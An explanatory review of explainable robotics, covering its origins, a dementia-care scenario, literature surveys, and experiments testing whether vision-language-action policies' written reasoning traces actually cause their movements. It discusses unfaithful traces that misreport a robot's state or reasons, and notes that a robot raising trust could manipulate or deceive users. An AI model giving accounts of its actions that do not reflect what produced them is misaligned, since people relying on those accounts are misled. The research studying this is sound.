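# Explainable Robotics: The Problems It Inherited from AI and Robotics, and What They Mean for Robots Among People

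## What explainable robotics is, and the problems it is said to have inherited

Explainable robotics is research on robots that can explain their actions, plans and failures to the people around them. It draws on explainable AI, the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable; automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions; and human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other. The explanations are mostly for non-engineers, such as patients, carers, factory workers and householders, who want to know why a robot did something unexpected.

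Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan (2020), in *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions*, presented explainable robotics as a new research area and called it critical to successfully deploying many applications that involve people. They added that it had inherited many of the unsolved problems of both AI and robotics, but they did not list those problems. Judging this claim requires working out which problems came from which field, and what it means for one field to inherit a problem from another.

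### What there is in a robot to explain

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) gives an example in which someone asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person might ask what it is doing (getting a drink from the pantry), how that will produce a cold one (it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice), or why it is going there at all. The robot can answer the why question with a cause ("Your younger brother drank it this morning") or a purpose (so that the person can have a cold drink when heading out later).

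The robot's sensors, such as cameras, microphones and touch sensors in the fingers, deliver raw signals. The software uses these signals to build a world model, a stored description of the objects, people and states around the robot. The model now includes the fact that the refrigerator holds no cold drinks. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal, in this case going to the pantry, taking the bottle, pouring the drink and adding ice. A policy turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but robots increasingly learn theirs from human demonstrations or by trial and error. A controller then converts each movement into motor commands and keeps correcting them as the arm moves.

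Some robots do not have these as separate pieces. *Which AI for robotics?* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot movements. Developers make them by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots moving, with the movements coded as if they were words. A robot that runs on such a model alone may have no separate planner whose plan a person could read.

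What would count as explaining the trip to the pantry? Setchi and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as a set of statements containing facts, beliefs, rules, context, causes and possible consequences. Sakai and Nagai offer something tighter, adapted from planning research, that depends on the listener. Let $\Pi$ stand for a decision-making space: the states the world can be in, the actions available, where each action leads and what it costs. A planning algorithm takes $\Pi$, together with a constraint such as optimality, and returns a plan or policy $\pi$. The robot works in its own space and arrives at $\pi_R$. The listener works in a different one, which the robot can only estimate; call the estimate $\Pi_U$. In slightly simplified notation, an explanation is a piece of information $\epsilon$ such that

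$\Pi_U + \epsilon \rightarrow \hat{\Pi}_U$, where planning in $\hat{\Pi}_U$ yields $\pi_R$.

In the drink example, the listener's space still contains a cold bottle in the refrigerator. Removing the bottle from that space lets the listener work out why the robot is going to the pantry. Planning researchers call this model reconciliation. Sakai and Nagai point out that stating $\pi_R$ itself is not an explanation, since "I am going to the pantry" does not answer the why question. They conclude that a robot needs a decision-making space that people can interpret, an estimate of the listener's space, a way to identify the difference that matters, and a way to express it in words or pictures.

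The formula does not require $\epsilon$ to be true. Suppose the robot went to the pantry because its map had the two doors swapped, and it told the story about the brother anyway. The listener would find the trip sensible, so the condition would hold. The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations therefore matters throughout the field. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the action, while a plausible one makes sense to the listener, whether or not it is faithful. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, aim for faithful explanations that track the robot's actual decision-making. Faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, holds that explanations are by nature incomplete approximations of the decision process, and that this is even more of a problem for robotics.

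A post-hoc explanation is one that a system constructs after the decision, often with separate software. The alternative is a system designed to be readable, such as a decision tree, where the path through the branches is the explanation. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful, but the way they are produced doesn't guarantee it, and checking requires experiments on the policy. Giving no explanation is not safe either. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable Agents and Robots* that people who get no explanation from a robot make one up, usually by crediting it with beliefs and intentions, and that their explanation may not match anything inside the machine.

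### The Cardiff paper and its dentures

Setchi and colleagues argue from the literature and one invented scenario. They report no experiment and built no robot. In arguing that explanation is critical, they first observe that patients do not normally question a physician's authority, yet would expect reasons from a robot that helps them through rehabilitation exercises or advises them to continue a treatment. They also cite earlier work which held that AI and robot systems are hindered from general acceptance in critical tasks because they cannot give comprehensive explanations. This makes it likely that people will want explanations. But Setchi and colleagues give no cases in which robots failed, or stayed out of use, because they could not explain themselves, and such cases would be needed to show that explanation is critical.

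The scenario involves a person in the early stages of dementia, a caregiver, family, friends and a robot. The robot has learned the daily routine from the caregiver, partly as facts (the prescribed medicines, the medical condition) and partly as procedures (how the caregiver gives the medicine, how to place the glass of water). It also takes part in conversations about a life story book, an annotated photo album that helps people with dementia recall people and events. It can consult thesauri, Wikipedia and a family tree.

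While the person is getting ready for a relative's visit, their speech becomes jumbled, especially on sounds that need the lips and teeth. The robot notices the change and considers possible causes: tiredness, stress, too much to drink, a stroke, migraine, a neurological disorder or medication. It gives each a low probability because the person has already taken the medicine, is smiling and looks healthy. It then widens the search to the room, compares the scene with a normal morning and detects an unusual object on the table. Using its knowledge sources, it identifies the object as dentures. It concludes that they belong to the person, who will need them for the visit.

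The robot then says, slowly and in simple words, that the dentures are on the table and asks whether the person wants them. The person looks confused and mumbles again. The robot tries giving a single reason: "You need your dentures to talk with your family." It has a longer explanation for the caregiver and the family, which follows its chain of reasoning: the person did not speak clearly but looked all right, the person's dentures were on the table, and the person needed them to talk with the family. The robot could give everyone the longer explanation, but the authors judge the short one more suitable for the person with dementia.

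The scenario is a good one, partly for reasons Setchi and colleagues do not discuss. The longer version leaves out what a caregiver would most want to hear, that the robot considered a stroke and dismissed it because the person was smiling and looked healthy. The robot's reasoning, unlike a learned policy, also consists of sentences from the start, so explaining it means choosing which ones to read out. Setchi and colleagues are aware of this difference, and write in their literature review that data-driven methods now outperform the older symbolic ones and have made the problem of explainability more acute.

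They name two research challenges. One is to develop algorithms that generate explanations from past experience, analogies and real-time data, and adapt them to a particular audience and purpose. As a guide to purpose, they use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of autonomy, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 2, the computer offers a full set of alternatives, so the explanation has to lay out the options. At level 5, it acts if the human approves, so the explanation has to justify a tentative decision. At level 8, it informs the human afterwards if asked, so the explanation is a retrospective account. They credit one earlier system with partial success. A robot that had learned from demonstrations to open a bottle could report that it pushed the cap three times and twisted it three times. This raised people's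 trust ratings, although the robot could not explain why it took those actions.

The other challenge is to build computational models of situational trust (which varies with the circumstances) and learned trust (which grows out of experience with the robot), along with algorithms that sense trust in real time. Setchi and colleagues suggest that a health care robot might infer trust from gestures, emotional feedback, physical and visual contact, and willingness to cooperate. They also ask, without answering, whether trust could serve as a "control variable", a term they do not define. In engineering, it would suggest a quantity that a system steers towards a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. A robot would then explain more when trust was too low and perhaps warn people when it was too high. This only makes sense if robots can measure trust, and it is only safe if the target is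 calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the robot is at the task. A robot that pushed trust steadily upwards would be manipulating its user. Setchi and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn that trust may not always be desirable, because a system could use it to deceive.

The remark about inheritance appears in the sentence that introduces these two challenges, which is odd because fitting an explanation to a listener and reading trust from a face belong at least as much to psychology as to AI or robotics. Likelier candidates for inherited problems appear earlier, in the paper's literature review: black-box models, biased data, privacy, cyberattacks, and responsibility for harm.

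### How the area formed

Programs could explain their decisions long before the field had its name. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, recall that some early expert systems, which reasoned from encoded expert knowledge, explained themselves simply by replaying the steps in their reasoning. In 1994 and 2004, other researchers described agents for simulated combat that recorded their decisions during a mission, gave reasons for them on request and answered questions about what might have happened instead.

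Langley and colleagues wanted this for robots that make their own plans. Their example is a military robot that carries out a mission with little human contact and then goes through a debriefing, where a commander may ask why it abandoned a high-priority goal for another. Such a robot should be able to explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it rejected; report what it did at different levels of detail; explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted; and put all this in terms of familiar beliefs, goals and activities. To do this, it needs an episodic memory that records the states, actions and values it considered. They knew of no system with all four abilities and said that the turn to statistical learning had made explanation harder to support. The dentures robot falls short of their standard because its account omits the causes it ruled out.

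In the same year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) approached the subject from law and ethics in *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics*. They warned regulators against treating decision-making algorithms, AI and robots as separate matters. They also asked how engineers could make systems interpretable without losing performance, and how anyone could hold a system accountable if it remained inscrutable.

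Human-robot interaction researchers used the term "explainable robotics" before the Cardiff paper did. It was a keyword for the workshop *Explainable Robotic Systems*, held at a conference in Chicago in March 2018. Its organisers worried about people's mental models, their ideas of what a robot can do and will do. People base these models on experience with living beings, so the models fit robots badly and can lead people to trust a robot too much or too little.

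Planning researchers organised at about the same time. In June 2018, ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, hosted a first workshop on explainable planning in Delft. The invited speaker, David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory, observed that all 11 projects in the explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, focused on machine learning, so it could have been called "XML rather than XAI". The questions in ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018) were instead about how a planner should justify that a plan is correct or good, or explain a particular step or the order of steps.

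The communities divided the subject by what they wanted explained. According to Sakai and Nagai, explainable AI looks for the basis of a judgement, such as the stripes that made a network output "zebra", and its results mostly help experts to debug. Explainable planning deals with decisions and sequences of actions. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to show what a policy has learned by trial and error, but Sakai and Nagai argue that such an agent can ultimately explain only that an action should maximise its total reward. Human-robot interaction starts from the person. Anjomshoae and colleagues reduce these approaches to two camps, data-driven explanation, which covers how inputs led to an output, and goal-driven explanation, which covers why a robot did something.

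As the number of research communities grew, so did the number of terms. The review *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter et al., 2020) covers transparency, interpretability, intelligibility, legibility, predictability and several other terms for much the same concern.

In July 2021, *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* published a special issue that opened with *Introduction to the Special Issue on Explainable Robotic Systems* by de Graaf, Dragan and colleagues (2021). *New Issue*, the contents list sent out by managing editor James Young (2021), lists seven articles after the introduction. At least two are about movement more than words. One covers how a robot can back off to show that it is giving way, and the other covers how it can hesitate with a gesture when a person reaches for the same object.

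In 2023 the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) hosted a workshop called *Explainable Robotics*. Its organisers wanted to know how explainable-AI (xAI) researchers had applied their techniques to robots and where roboticists had needed to develop their own, because they suspected that "xAI for 'agents' may not be good for 'robots'". The programme ranged from deep policy networks for manipulation to planning with mental models. It also included a dissenting paper by Gabriele Trovato and colleagues, who proposed in its subtitle that robots may not have to be explicable.

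### What two literature reviews found missing

Anjomshoae and colleagues collected 303 papers on agents and robots that explain themselves and kept 62, all from the decade to 2018 and 30 of them from the last two years. Of these studies, 32% had no evaluation, and most of the user studies in the rest used fairly simple scenarios. In 39 papers the researchers drew on no theory of how people explain things. Only 16% adapted the explanation to the user, or to both the user and the context. The Cardiff authors would put this ability first a year later. Text made up 47% of the ways of presenting an explanation, and speech 3%. Three papers used neural networks, while nine used architectures built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. This difference is partly due to the selection, because the reviewers left out work on interpreting machine-learning models. Even so, researchers on goal-driven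 explanation had worked mainly on machines whose reasons were already explicit.

Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, narrowed 803 search results to 22 papers, published between 2018 and 2023, that implemented an explanation method. Eighteen of the 22 tested it only in simulation. Sixteen dealt with navigation and three with perception, although the dentures scenario depends on perception throughout. None fell into the reviewers' health care category. Half proposed no way to evaluate the explanations, and that share may well be higher across the field, since the reviewers scored candidate papers for quality, gave points for having an evaluation method, and dropped the low scorers. They concluded that the field lacks both an agreed concept of explanation and a standard way to assess one.

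The two teams counted different things, so the rise from a third without evaluation to a half is not evidence of a decline in evaluation. The later review is also dated. Only one of its 22 papers used a large language model, to interpret a robot's log files, and the review does not cover vision-language-action models.

### Three things "inherited" could mean

Explainable robotics can inherit a problem from AI or robotics unchanged, or inherit one that becomes harder because the system has a body. Other problems exist in neither field and arise only when the two are combined. These are not strictly inherited, but they include some stubborn cases. The kind of problem determines who has to solve it. If a problem is unchanged, roboticists can wait for AI researchers to solve it. If a body makes it harder, a solution for software is only a start. If it comes from the combination, progress in either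 field alone may do nothing to solve it.

The opacity of neural networks is the clearest example of a problem that explainable robotics inherited unchanged from AI. Weber and Wermter (2020), in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability*, discuss a child-like humanoid robot called NICO that recognises objects with a standard image classifier. The network is as hard to interpret in NICO as it is on a server. Wachter and colleagues hold that the same is true of all the concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, which "have the same genesis" whatever the mix of hardware and software. A security robot and a predictive policing program both identify threats by automated processing, so people have the same wish to understand them. This argument is persuasive, but the same methods may not satisfy that wish in both cases.

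Weber and Wermter argue that methods for explaining neural networks often will not work for robots. Most of these methods mark the parts of the input that mattered. Grad-CAM, a typical example, traces gradients back from the network's classification into its earlier layers to produce a heatmap. A researcher lays the heatmap over the picture to see which regions counted towards a label such as "apple". A humanoid robot generally communicates through speech, gesture and facial expression, which cannot usefully convey a heatmap. Even if they could, the heatmap would not help much, because people do not think in pixels.

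In their example, a person asks NICO for one object and it picks up another. If NICO misunderstood the command, a relevance method can find the words that most influenced its interpretation, and NICO can say them aloud, which is a decent explanation. If it misclassified the object, the same kind of method produces only a heatmap, a patch of coloured pixels. The user never sees the heatmap, but NICO can draw a box around the hot region to locate an apple, even though it was trained only to recognise apples.

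A screen might help a robot explain itself. Some humanoids go beyond the channels humans use to communicate, and Kerzel (2022), also working with NICO in Hamburg, describes ways to draw verbal and multimodal explanations from neural modules. But Weber and Wermter raise a further objection that better channels don't resolve. Most of these explanation methods are local, meaning that they explain one decision without guaranteeing a similar decision in a similar situation. This may be tolerable for someone checking a classifier. People beside a robot, however, use explanations to predict what it will do next, and Weber and Wermter warn that generalising from a local rule could prove catastrophic.

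Billard and colleagues write that the non-explainability of many deep-learning models becomes more critical in robots, because a robot near people can hurt them. They argue that no regulator would approve such machines unless their behaviour can be predicted and their failures explained and corrected, which they judged in 2025 was not feasible with purely learned control. This argument shows that opacity has worse consequences in a robot, not that it is harder to remove. Other items on their list do make explaining harder. For example, they want robots that go on learning throughout their working lives, so an explanation that was faithful when it was given may later describe a policy the robot no longer uses.

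Participants in a 2023 workshop, *Human-Robot Interaction for Explainability in Robotics*, noted that people tend to anthropomorphise robots because of their physical bodies, and expect better explanations from them than from AI on a screen. But a body also gives a robot another way to communicate. Belkaid's *Explanation through behavior* explores whether a robot's visible behaviour could give people insight into its hidden processes, through the same brain mechanisms they use to understand one another.

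One problem that comes from combining AI and robotics is explaining how a robot's parts affect each other. Many robots pair symbolic software for goals and plans with neural networks for perception. Weber and Wermter observe that researchers explain the two separately, using words for the goals and heatmaps for the perception. But what the robot perceives affects which goals it adopts, and users have to work out that connection themselves. This problem doesn't arise for a planner with perfect input or an image classifier that never acts.

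The other problem concerns what people think a robot knows. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) argue that explaining a robot depends on people's ability to judge what it believes about the objects and events around it, and that most people do not understand robots' perceptual systems well enough to do so. They call the problem unique to social robotics. A chatbot does not share a physical space with its user, and a robot in a fenced-off factory cell has no one around to misjudge it. At the 2023 ICRA workshop, Thellman and de Graaf extended the problem to beliefs about beliefs. The dentures scenario involves both kinds of judgement. The robot has to work out that the person does not realise the dentures are missing, and the caregiver who hears that the person "looked ok" has to guess how much a robot can tell from a face.

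## Finding out why a learned robot policy acted

Unlike the dentures robot, a vision-language-action model (VLA) has no sentences to read out unless its developers train it to write some. Even then, the sentences may have little to do with the robot's movement. Unfaithful reasoning is another problem inherited from AI. Language-model researchers had already found that a model can write convincing reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

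### From image and instruction to movement

Much of the research on this problem uses π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes its two parts. The first is a vision-language model called PaliGemma. It receives the camera images and the instruction as tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a patch of an image or a piece of a word. Each layer of the model updates these numbers, and researchers call the intermediate results activations. The second part, the action expert, is a smaller network of 18 layers that draws on PaliGemma's activations at every layer. It starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a sequence of 50 small movements. Each movement consists of seven numbers, of which three shift the hand, three turn it, and one opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source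 model, instead picks each of the seven numbers from 256 possible values, much as a language model picks its next word.

In classical robotics, engineers write explicit models of an arm's geometry, dynamics and control, and can inspect them when something goes wrong. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that methods for interpreting VLAs fall far short of this. An engineer can print every number inside a VLA such as π0.5, but nothing marks which numbers represent the robot's goal or its reason for acting.

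### Policies that write before they move

Some developers train the policy to write a reasoning trace before acting. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Do What You Say*, 2025) made such a policy from π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The policy produces a marker that switches it to text, then writes the full list of steps, the steps already done, and the next step, such as picking up the soup. A second marker switches it to movement, and the arm moves until the policy produces the text marker again.

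Each training demonstration came with one instruction and no reasons. Wu and colleagues had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, break the instruction into steps and use the video to find when each step ended, and they checked the results by hand. The policy then learned to predict both the text and the movements, so it learned to write plausible text about somebody else's demonstration. The text will also be faithful if the policy came to base its movements on it, but the training didn't require that, because a policy can often predict the right movement from the images and the instruction alone.

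### When a trace counts as the reason

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, formally set out what faithfulness would require. They first distinguish faithful traces from functional ones, which improve what the policy does when it writes them. A trace can be functional without being faithful, or the reverse.

Their example is a self-driving car. Let $o$ stand for what the car observes, $z$ for the trace it writes and $a$ for the path it then plans. A policy that writes first has the form

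$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$

The first factor is the probability of writing the trace $z$ given the observation $o$, and the second is the probability of planning a path given both. Faithfulness can fail in the second factor, because the path may depend directly on $o$ and not on $z$.

Foutter and colleagues divide the trace into three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a named manoeuvre such as "keep lane" or "turn right" ($z_3$). In a fully faithful policy, each part would depend only on the one before it:

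$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3)$

The observation now appears only at the start, so it can affect the path only through the words. To test whether a policy works like this, an experimenter overwrites part $k$ of the trace with different text $z_k'$, an intervention written $do(z_k = z_k')$, and looks at the path. For a faithful policy,

$p(a \mid do(z_k = z_k'), o, z_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:3} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_k')}\,[\,p(a \mid z_3)\,]$

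$z_{<k}$ stands for the earlier parts of the trace. On the right-hand side, the later parts follow from the new text, and the path follows from the last part. If an experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, even though the camera image still suggests keeping to the lane.

This requirement is too strict if taken literally. "Turn right" does not specify how sharply the road bends, and a car that steered by those two words alone would drive off the road. Any usable driving policy has to use visual information about the road to plan the path. A more realistic test would be whether the words determine which manoeuvre the policy chooses.

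Interventions are also impractical to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues derive a cheaper test that needs only the finished trace. It checks five pairs: whether the description fits the observation, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, the path fits the manoeuvre, and the path fits the justification. Each check $R(u,v)$ returns 1 or 0, and the score for the whole trace $\tau$ is their product over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of five pairs:

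$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$

Failing any one check makes the score 0. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy, judged by a perfect checker, always scores 1, so passing is necessary for faithfulness, but an unfaithful policy can also pass. Suppose one part of a network brakes whenever it detects red tail lights, while another part writes in the trace that a lorry has stopped ahead, so the car should stop. There is a lorry, it has stopped, and the car stops too, so all five checks pass, even though the car would have braked the same way if the trace had been blank.

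The proof of necessity also has a weakness, because it assumes that each step of a faithful policy follows sensibly from the one before. Suppose a car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that a pedestrian is crossing, and brakes because of that sentence. The trace is faithful, and an accident investigator would want to read it, but it fails the first check because there was no pedestrian. Training a policy to pass the checks therefore rewards it partly for describing the road correctly, rather than for reporting what produced the action.

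Before training anything, Foutter and colleagues checked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of reasoning VLAs for driving. The first had only learned to imitate annotated demonstrations, while the second had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. For 200 samples, an annotator saw the camera image and both versions' reasoning traces, and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned a path closer to the expert's. Better traces were only weakly linked to better paths. The second version's path improved most reliably where its trace was also better, but it also improved in some cases where both traces misdescribed the scene, and in others where the annotator preferred the first version's trace. This suggests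 that the path doesn't depend much on the trace, but the 200 samples were split into small groups, and a correlation can't show what caused the path.

They then trained a small vision-language model, named Pinocchio, to carry out the five checks, and rewarded a driving policy both for passing them and for staying close to the expert's path. On about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the policy's traces passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a policy rewarded for reasoning like the expert annotations and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its path. The paper reports these differences as gains of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. However, the policy's paths were about 4% further from the expert's than those of the path-only policy. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and scored the final traces, so some of the gain may come from matching Gemini's judgements.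 Those judgements look fairly sound, since on 100 traces Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

In the last experiment, the researchers used Gemini to paint a hazard, such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist, into each of 66 of the German scenes. A faithful policy should change both its words and its path, and the words should account for the path. The new policy did this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which gives the reported 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness. That is about five scenes against three, too few to rank the policies. The new policy's path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its words did so in only 18.2%. So in most of the scenes where the car reacted well, its trace did not explain the reaction.

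### Changing the words to see whether the movement changes

The direct way to find out whether a trace affects a robot's actions is to edit the trace and watch the robot. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on two policies. In one scene, the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left on a yellow arrow, but its trace mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight on, and it planned to keep going. When the researchers substituted a trace that mentioned the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop, and its error fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres. The other policy, DeepThinkVLA, controls a simulated arm. Its trace described the gripper as holding the cream cheese when the arm was still approaching it, and correcting this error hardly changed the arm's movement.

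The difference also appeared at a larger scale. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to read a trace as the policy generates it, estimate whether the finished trace will be correct, and shift the choice of the next word when the estimate is low. This raised the share of correct traces from Alpamayo from 75.9% to 90.0% and cut its collision rate on 300 difficult clips by 30.4%. For DeepThinkVLA, it raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but success over 1,509 simulated episodes stayed about the same. Without the added model, about three in ten of DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip were false, which would worry anyone who relied on such a robot's account of itself. The error rate in ordinary use may be lower, because the test scenes seem to come from a pool in which the policy had contradicted itself.

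DeepThinkVLA's traces do have some effect on its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment on the same policy that swapped the objects named in the text. Given a corrupted instruction but the trace that belonged to the correct one, the policy recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success it had lost. When only the trace was altered, success fell by 20.8 points. Karnik and colleagues' summary of that work suggests why their own result was different: the policy's movements are sensitive to which objects the trace mentions, but not to the order of the steps or the words for position. So "cream cheese" probably affects the movement, while "is now in the gripper" has little effect. A listener can't tell from the text which words affect the movement, so developers would have to test each policy, and probably each kind of statement in its traces.

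### Checking a stated plan against the movement

The method in *Do What You Say* keeps the written plan fixed and searches for a movement that carries it out. After the policy writes its next step, it proposes ten different movement sequences, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then compares the plan with an image from the start of the episode and an image of the predicted ending, and answers yes or no to whether the plan has been fulfilled. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

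The check addresses a fault that Wu and colleagues found in a policy trained only on the familiar tasks. Its written plans for those tasks were always correct, and most of its failures came from movements that didn't match the plans. For example, the arm might grasp the cream cheese after the policy had written that it would pick up the soup. With the check, success on familiar tasks reached 94% to 97%. Success fell to 45% with an unfamiliar background and camera angle, but was still more than 17 points above the next best method.

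The check can't detect a wrong plan. If the policy misinterprets the request and writes that it will fetch the butter, GPT-4o will approve any movement that fetches the butter. GPT-4o is given only the beginning and the predicted end, so it can also miss what happens on the way, such as the arm passing too close to someone's face. Wu and colleagues add that it misjudges fine contact between gripper and object, and scenes where one thing hides another. The check also doesn't establish faithfulness in Foutter and colleagues' sense, because choosing from ten attempts the one that fits the written plan makes the movement match the plan without making the plan its cause.

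Wu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where the predictions came from copies of the simulator. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either would affect the method's results. If that worked, a statement such as "I am going to pick up the soup" would give people near the robot a forecast that a separate system had checked. A good forecast may help them keep out of the way more than a reason would.

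These methods all need a policy that writes text, but some developers are moving away from text. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is a poor medium for control because one sentence covers many separate movements and conveys little about the geometry of the next. Their policy computes intermediate "thoughts" as lists of numbers. During training, a second copy of the network has to predict the right movements from the same thoughts, and the design blocks some of the ways the policy could produce movements without using them. Average success on parts of real tasks was 40.4% higher than with π0.5 on one robot and 26.3% higher on another. These thoughts may well influence the movement more than a written trace does, but users couldn't read them, so explaining such a policy means working from its activations.

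### Moving activations from one task into another

Grant and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment of this kind, on five VLAs. They recorded a policy's activations at every moment while it completed one task, A. They then gave the policy a different scene and instruction, task B, and kept overwriting its activations with those recorded during A as it worked. In π0.5, they did this in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, for all 50 movements in each run. Finally, they compared the resulting movements with those the policy normally made in each task.

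The experiment was meant to show whether the recorded activations represented a task, such as putting the soup in the basket, or a path through space. If they represented a task, the policy might apply it to the new scene. If they represented a path, the arm would retrace the one from task A regardless of what was on the table. The arm mostly retraced the path. The override rate is the share of moments at which the movement resembled task A more than task B.

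| Policy | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

These rates leave out near-ties, which made up 0.3% of moments for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so the X-VLA figure is less reliable than it looks. The two low rates should be compared with 50%, the override rate expected by chance. Random activations of the same size produced about that rate in π0.5. The low rates also average very different results. In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% when the researchers injected activations into the action expert and 25.6% when they used the vision-language half. In GR00T, it ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across groups of tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two halves alternate, but their injection was also weaker in that model because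 it replaced only part of what each layer passed on.

They repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm, using π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. Injected activations made the arm perform the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the injection. They then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres from its original place. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old place, closed its gripper once and released at the recorded position. The gripper closed on air if nothing was there, and picked up the wrong block if another block was there.

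This is less surprising than it sounds, because layers 16 and 17 are the last two in the action expert, and overwriting them leaves little of the live computation. Grant and colleagues report that in simulation the output matched the recorded action exactly when they also reused the random noise from the recorded run. They reused the noise on the physical arm too, so the arm was more or less playing back a recording. A conventional robot would also go to the old place if someone overwrote its target coordinates. Even an equal mixture of live and recorded activations produced task A's movements in 34 of 35 simulated runs. But the experiment mainly shows that by the last layers the policy is working with positions rather than objects. It does not show that an undisturbed policy moves blindly, since the same policy reached for the object in its new place when nothing was injected.

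Suppose a robot running on π0.5 announces "I am picking up the cup". A bystander would take this to mean that the robot will follow the cup if someone moves it, won't take a glass standing in the same spot, and is acting on its instructions. The injection experiment doesn't show whether these expectations are right, but tests on undisturbed policies give some reason to doubt them. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small changes in the positions of objects reduced OpenVLA and π0 to no successes, and π0.5 to 38% at best. In their own tests, they told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded at 96% of tasks in which the scene made the goal obvious.

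A simple classifier could still identify the type of instruction from the activations in the policies' late layers with over 99% accuracy, but the policies made little use of this information when the scene suggested a task. Explanations built by decoding activations can therefore mislead, because the decoded content can be accurate and still have no effect on the action. "I am moving to where I located the cup" would be a safer explanation for this robot to give, although even that would need testing with the cup in unfamiliar places.

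### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A more precise method than injecting activations wholesale is to find meaningful parts of the activations, change them one at a time and see what the robot does. Researchers call this steering. Häon and colleagues were the first to try it on VLAs. A VLA begins as a vision-language model, and many of its neurons still push the output towards particular words. They grouped neurons whose words related to speed or direction and forced a group to stay active while the robot worked. In simulation, the "fast" group produced on average 27.73% more hand movement than the "slow" group. They also compared slow with fast and low with high on a physical UR5 arm. Concepts the model learned from language therefore still have some causal influence on movement.

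The usual view is that a single neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts, which limits what anyone can learn from neurons alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the concepts. It takes a list of activations $h$, turns it into a list of features $z$ of which only a few are active at once, and rebuilds the original from them:

$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$

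The network learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,096 activations in OpenVLA into 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time. It steered with feature $i$ by adding $(\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$ to the activations, where $d_i$ is the direction that the feature contributes. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 switches the feature off, and values above 1 strengthen it.

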